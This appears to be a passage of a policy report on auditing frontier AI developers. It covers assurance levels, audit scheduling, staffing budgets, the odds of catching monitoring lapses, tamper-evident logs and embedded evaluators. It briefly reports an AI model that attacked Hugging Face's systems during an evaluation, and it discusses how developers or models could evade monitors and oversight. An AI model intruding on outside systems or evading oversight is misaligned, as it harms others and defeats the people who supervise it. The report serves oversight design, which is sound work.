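| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 292 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 146 days |

The first audit would have been out of date on OpenAI's newest model within a month, and METR reviewed three more sets of OpenAI models before the second audit. The true number of changes is probably higher, since the jump from version 5.1 to 5.6 suggests that METR did not review every release. The list also leaves out the internal model that was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, less than six months after the second hypothetical audit.

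Some of the audit's findings would have remained valid for longer. The rules on who can stop a release or how staff report a safety concern may stay the same through several models. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose auditing each part of a company as often as that part changes.

### Yearly reviews, events and continuous monitoring

Under the proposal, auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year. They also review the decisions and precautions involved whenever there is a new training run, a release or a serious incident. Software monitors whatever can change from day to day, such as a model's public behaviour and filter settings, and alerts the auditors when any of these moves outside agreed limits.

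The auditor also states the conditions under which each conclusion holds. For example, an auditor might confirm that the safeguards work for one version of a model with web access switched off. If the developer switches it on, the confirmation lapses until the auditor rechecks the safeguards. Similarly, under some aviation approvals, an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply for an amendment.

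It is hard to decide which changes are large enough to require a review, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this. If every small adjustment led to a review, the auditors would have no time for anything else, but a developer allowed to decide for itself could call a large change small.

Existing reporting duties are a poor substitute for the programme's own list of events. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger mandatory reporting in California. The state's law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and this attack began during an evaluation. An audit agreement could instead name the events in advance, including any intrusion into another organisation's computers and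 any suspension of monitoring for more than a day.

### What each assurance level lets an auditor conclude

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much trust an audit deserves. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
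| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, testing the model from outside with some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Practice that differs from the documents, and undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | The company's test results can be reproduced, and it followed its own rule for this release | Problems in anything not sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
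| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and the right to examine any decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, checks on the hardware and short-notice inspections | The company kept to agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

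Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They gave early and late 2027 as possible dates for the two highest levels, if large investments began soon.

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 fall somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2, the two lowest levels. Transluce has only six weeks, which is typical of AAL-1, but it can read the company's safety case (its structured argument that a system is safe) and many transcripts from earlier training, which is AAL-2 access. Apollo Research has four months, which is long enough for AAL-2, but its work covers only one kind of risk.

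AAL-2 depends heavily on sampling. If a company made 100 decisions to release or change a model last year and skipped a required check in ten of them, an auditor who examines ten decisions at random has about a one in three chance of finding none of the skipped checks. Examining 20 reduces that chance to about one in ten. If the company chooses which ten decisions the auditor examines, the auditor may learn nothing about the other 90.

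### Cost, people and dependence

Cost is the weakest objection for companies this large, because a $1 million AAL-2 audit would take a tiny share of the revenue of even the smallest company covered by the Illinois law. A more worrying problem is that the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation is also $1 million. A company that cared only about the immediate expense would save nothing by having a thorough audit instead of paying the fine, so it would have a reason to look for a cheaper, shallower audit. The regulator would therefore need to say what depth it expects.

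A stronger objection is that qualified auditors are hard to find. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics to do some of the work, and letting recent employees of AI companies advise on narrow technical questions without leading an audit. They also warn that small audit organisations may avoid the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, and propose limited legal protection for those that follow good practice.

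Having so few AI developers to audit also makes it harder for auditors to be financially independent. Independence rules in other fields often treat a client as too important if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that earned the same amount from each of eight AI developers would get 12.5% of its fees from each, which is above the 10% limit. With three clients, the share would be 33%. Paying auditors from a central fund, as in Gujarat, would avoid this problem, and Brundage and colleagues think that at AAL-3 someone other than the auditee must pay.

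Auditors who take no fee still depend on developers for access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes how METR and Redwood Research, the non-profits that investigated the Hugging Face attack, changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that they took account of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident when drafting and redacting the report.

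That admission is unusually frank, and it is better evidence of dependence than general suspicion about motives. Auditors without a legal right of access could draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as Brundage and colleagues propose and as financial auditors may do.

### A budget for eight developers

A programme's designers can test these ideas by counting staff-days. Suppose a hypothetical programme has eight developers and 48 auditors. If each auditor has 160 days a year for audits after leave, training and other duties, the programme has 48 × 160 = 7,680 staff-days a year. The table also shows a plan for half the staff.

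| Work | With 48 auditors | Staff-days | With 24 auditors | Staff-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | 8 a year, 400 days each | 3,200 | 4 a year, 300 days each | 1,200 |
| Reviews after events | 48 a year, 50 days each | 2,400 | 28 a year, 50 days each | 1,400 |
| Unannounced short visits | 32 a year, 30 days each | 960 | 32 a year, 20 days each | 640 |
| Re-checks of earlier findings | As needed | 1,120 | As needed | 600 |
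| Total | | 7,680 | | 3,840 |

Ten people could complete a 400-staff-day review in eight weeks, but Apollo's assessment of a single kind of risk at OpenAI will take about 480 staff-days, counting 20 working days a month. A full review covers several kinds of risk, so auditors have to sample and report what they left out.

Each review after an event is allotted 50 staff-days, enough for five people to work for two weeks. By comparison, the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a total of 18 staff-days on site. The budget allows an average of six reviews per developer, but the auditors should hold all 48 reviews in a common pool, because one company may have ten important events in a year and another only two.

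Even with 48 auditors, a programme could run short of one kind of specialist. If only six of the auditors can read the code that trains a model, they have 960 days a year between them. If each of the 48 event reviews needs 20 of those days, none would be left for the full reviews.

With half the staff, auditors can cut the full reviews most because these cover what changes most slowly. Each developer would have a full review every two years, and the auditors would save time by leaving out matters that a recent event review had covered. Where the law requires a yearly audit, they could spend 150 days on each developer every year and cover half the subjects each time, which would take the same total time. Either way, some findings about governance would be two years old before auditors checked them again.

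Twenty of the 48 events would go without a review. Auditors should review serious incidents first, followed by new models with much greater abilities and systems that have gained wider access to other computers. They should use a few of the remaining reviews for randomly chosen changes that appear minor, to learn whether those changes really are minor.

The smaller programme keeps all 32 unannounced, week-long visits but sends four people instead of six. Each team would check fewer safeguards and should report which ones it checked. Cutting the visits to 16 would save another 320 days but greatly reduce the chance of catching a temporary lapse.

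### The chance of catching a 13-week lapse

A developer might promise that a person will look at every serious alert from its monitoring system, but then move those people to other work for 13 weeks before an important launch. If the system doesn't store unread alerts, there will be no record of the lapse.

An auditor who comes on a known date will never catch this, because the developer can put its staff back the week before. If visits come at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance that at least one falls within the 13 weeks (a quarter of a year) is

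1 − e^(−r × 0.25)

| Visits a year | Chance of catching a 13-week lapse | Chance of catching a 2-week lapse |
|---|---|---|
| On known dates that the developer can prepare for | 0% | 0% |
| Two at random | 39% | 7% |
| Four at random | 63% | 14% |

These figures assume that a team on site always notices the problem. If it notices only half the time, four visits are only as effective as two with perfect detection, and the chance of catching the 13-week lapse falls to 39%. Frequent visits can therefore lose their advantage if they are shorter and miss more.

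The formula also assumes that a visit is equally likely at any time. If every developer knew that it would get exactly four visits a year, it could relax after the fourth. The programme should therefore choose the developer for each of its 32 visits at random from all eight, without promising any of them a particular number.

Even with four visits, inspectors would usually miss a two-week lapse. Doubling the visits to eight would raise the chance of catching it to only 26%, while better records would help much more.

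### How complete, protected records change the calculation

Now suppose the monitoring system keeps a record of every alert, with the time and the reviewer's name, for more than a year. An auditor picks ten random days from the past year and looks for unreviewed alerts. The chance that all ten fall outside the 13-week lapse is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so the auditor has a 94% chance of finding it. Software that checks every day of the year would find the two-week lapse as well.

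If the developer fails to review alerts on time, it can't correct that later, so a fixed date is adequate for this audit. But with yearly checks, auditors could discover the lapse almost a year after it began, when the model has long been in use. Automatic checks could find it within a day, and unannounced visits would then be most useful for things the records don't cover.

All this depends on the records being complete. If the developer deletes them after 90 days, a yearly audit can examine only the last quarter of the year. If the monitoring system was never connected to a new internal tool, the log will contain no alerts from that tool and will look reassuring. The auditor needs to compare the log with a list of everything that was running.

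According to Reuters, the researchers in the Hugging Face investigation received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps. Less careful researchers might have written the report from the incomplete set. Numbering the records in sequence would help, because an auditor who receives records 1 to 5,000 and 5,201 to 9,000 knows that 200 are missing.

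The records also need protection from the developer that keeps them. One method adds to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing an old entry makes all the later codes wrong. The developer could still recalculate every code, unless it regularly sends the latest one to an outside body. This method reveals later changes, but it can't show that an entry was true when it was made or that the developer recorded everything. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues would therefore add checks on the hardware and rewards for employees who report hidden computing.

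### Embedded evaluators or visiting auditors

An embedded evaluator might notice within days that nobody is reviewing alerts. They can also ask an engineer what a confusing log entry means, and learn of a planned training run while there is still time to change it. Visiting auditors may need weeks to understand the same systems and may arrive after decisions about the run have been made.

The value of this closer access depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much access each network had to a model's internal workings, how many queries it could make, and its size, which they used as a proxy for computing power.

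For measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, more questions and more computing power helped more than a view of its internal workings. Internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had secretly replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different input. For detecting lies by four large language models, the first layer of internal access was crucial, while more data and computing power helped modestly. When the lies were of kinds absent from the auditing networks' training, more computing power helped, but seeing more layers did not always help.

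An outsider without full access could therefore sometimes compensate by running more tests, so auditors and developers could negotiate over how much access to trade for how many tests. The experiments don't establish how many tests would be enough at a real company. The first two tasks used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, and the researchers knew the right answers, which a real auditor would not. The researchers also say that other audit methods might do better with the same resources. Questioning a model, however extensively, can't show whether managers ignored a warning.

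Evaluators embedded in a company see the same colleagues every day, and that familiarity may make them more lenient. Factory auditors recorded fewer violations at suppliers they had visited before. The company can also control who those colleagues are. NPR reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule would give an employee good reason not to try reporting a problem to the team confidentially.

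Reuters reports that AI developers feared embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and that the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The fear is reasonable, but employees may speak less freely with a colleague watching, and the ban would prevent evaluators from comparing companies, which Brundage and colleagues consider one of the main benefits of outside audits.

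Placing three full-time evaluators at each of the eight developers would also take 24 of the 48 auditors, so the rest of the programme would have to run on the half-staff plan.

Control over the publication of evaluators' reports was still changing in October 2026. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. This gives new evaluators the least freedom, although they are also the least familiar with the company. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

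A sensible programme would use embedded evaluators where access and speed matter most, such as during a large training run, and move them to another company after a year or two. It would leave the overall verdict to visiting auditors from a different organisation, who would repeat some of the embedded team's checks. If the visiting auditors found that the embedded team had missed obvious problems, the programme could replace the team before the next training run. If the developer chooses both groups, neither is independent enough, so an outside body should assign at least the visiting auditors.

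### The minimum public report

Developers and auditors should agree on what the report will contain before either knows the results. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and to include a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The entries below, for an invented developer, contain the minimum an outsider would need.

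| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Whether staff reviewed serious alerts from six of the company's 40 model versions, at AAL-2 |
| Dates | On site from 1 to 26 March 2027, using records from the previous 12 months |
| Access refused | Two of 31 requests: staff messages, which the company called private, and one model's training code, which it called a trade secret |
| Areas not examined | The other 34 versions, biological risks and the security of buildings |
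| Redactions | Three passages: two describe a security weakness and will appear on 1 June, and one contains a trade secret |
| Findings | Nobody reviewed alerts from 4 May to 2 August 2026 |
| Developer's reply | It accepts the finding and will assign two more reviewers by 1 May, but disputes that the lapse was dangerous |

The other entries show readers that the auditors examined fewer than a sixth of the company's model versions and did not see the messages that might show who moved the reviewers. If the report contained only the finding and the reply, readers might assume that everything else was in order.

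As in other inspections, someone outside the company should approve the redactions. The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* suggests an independent reviewer with security expertise. The public version would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redaction and whether there was any serious disagreement.
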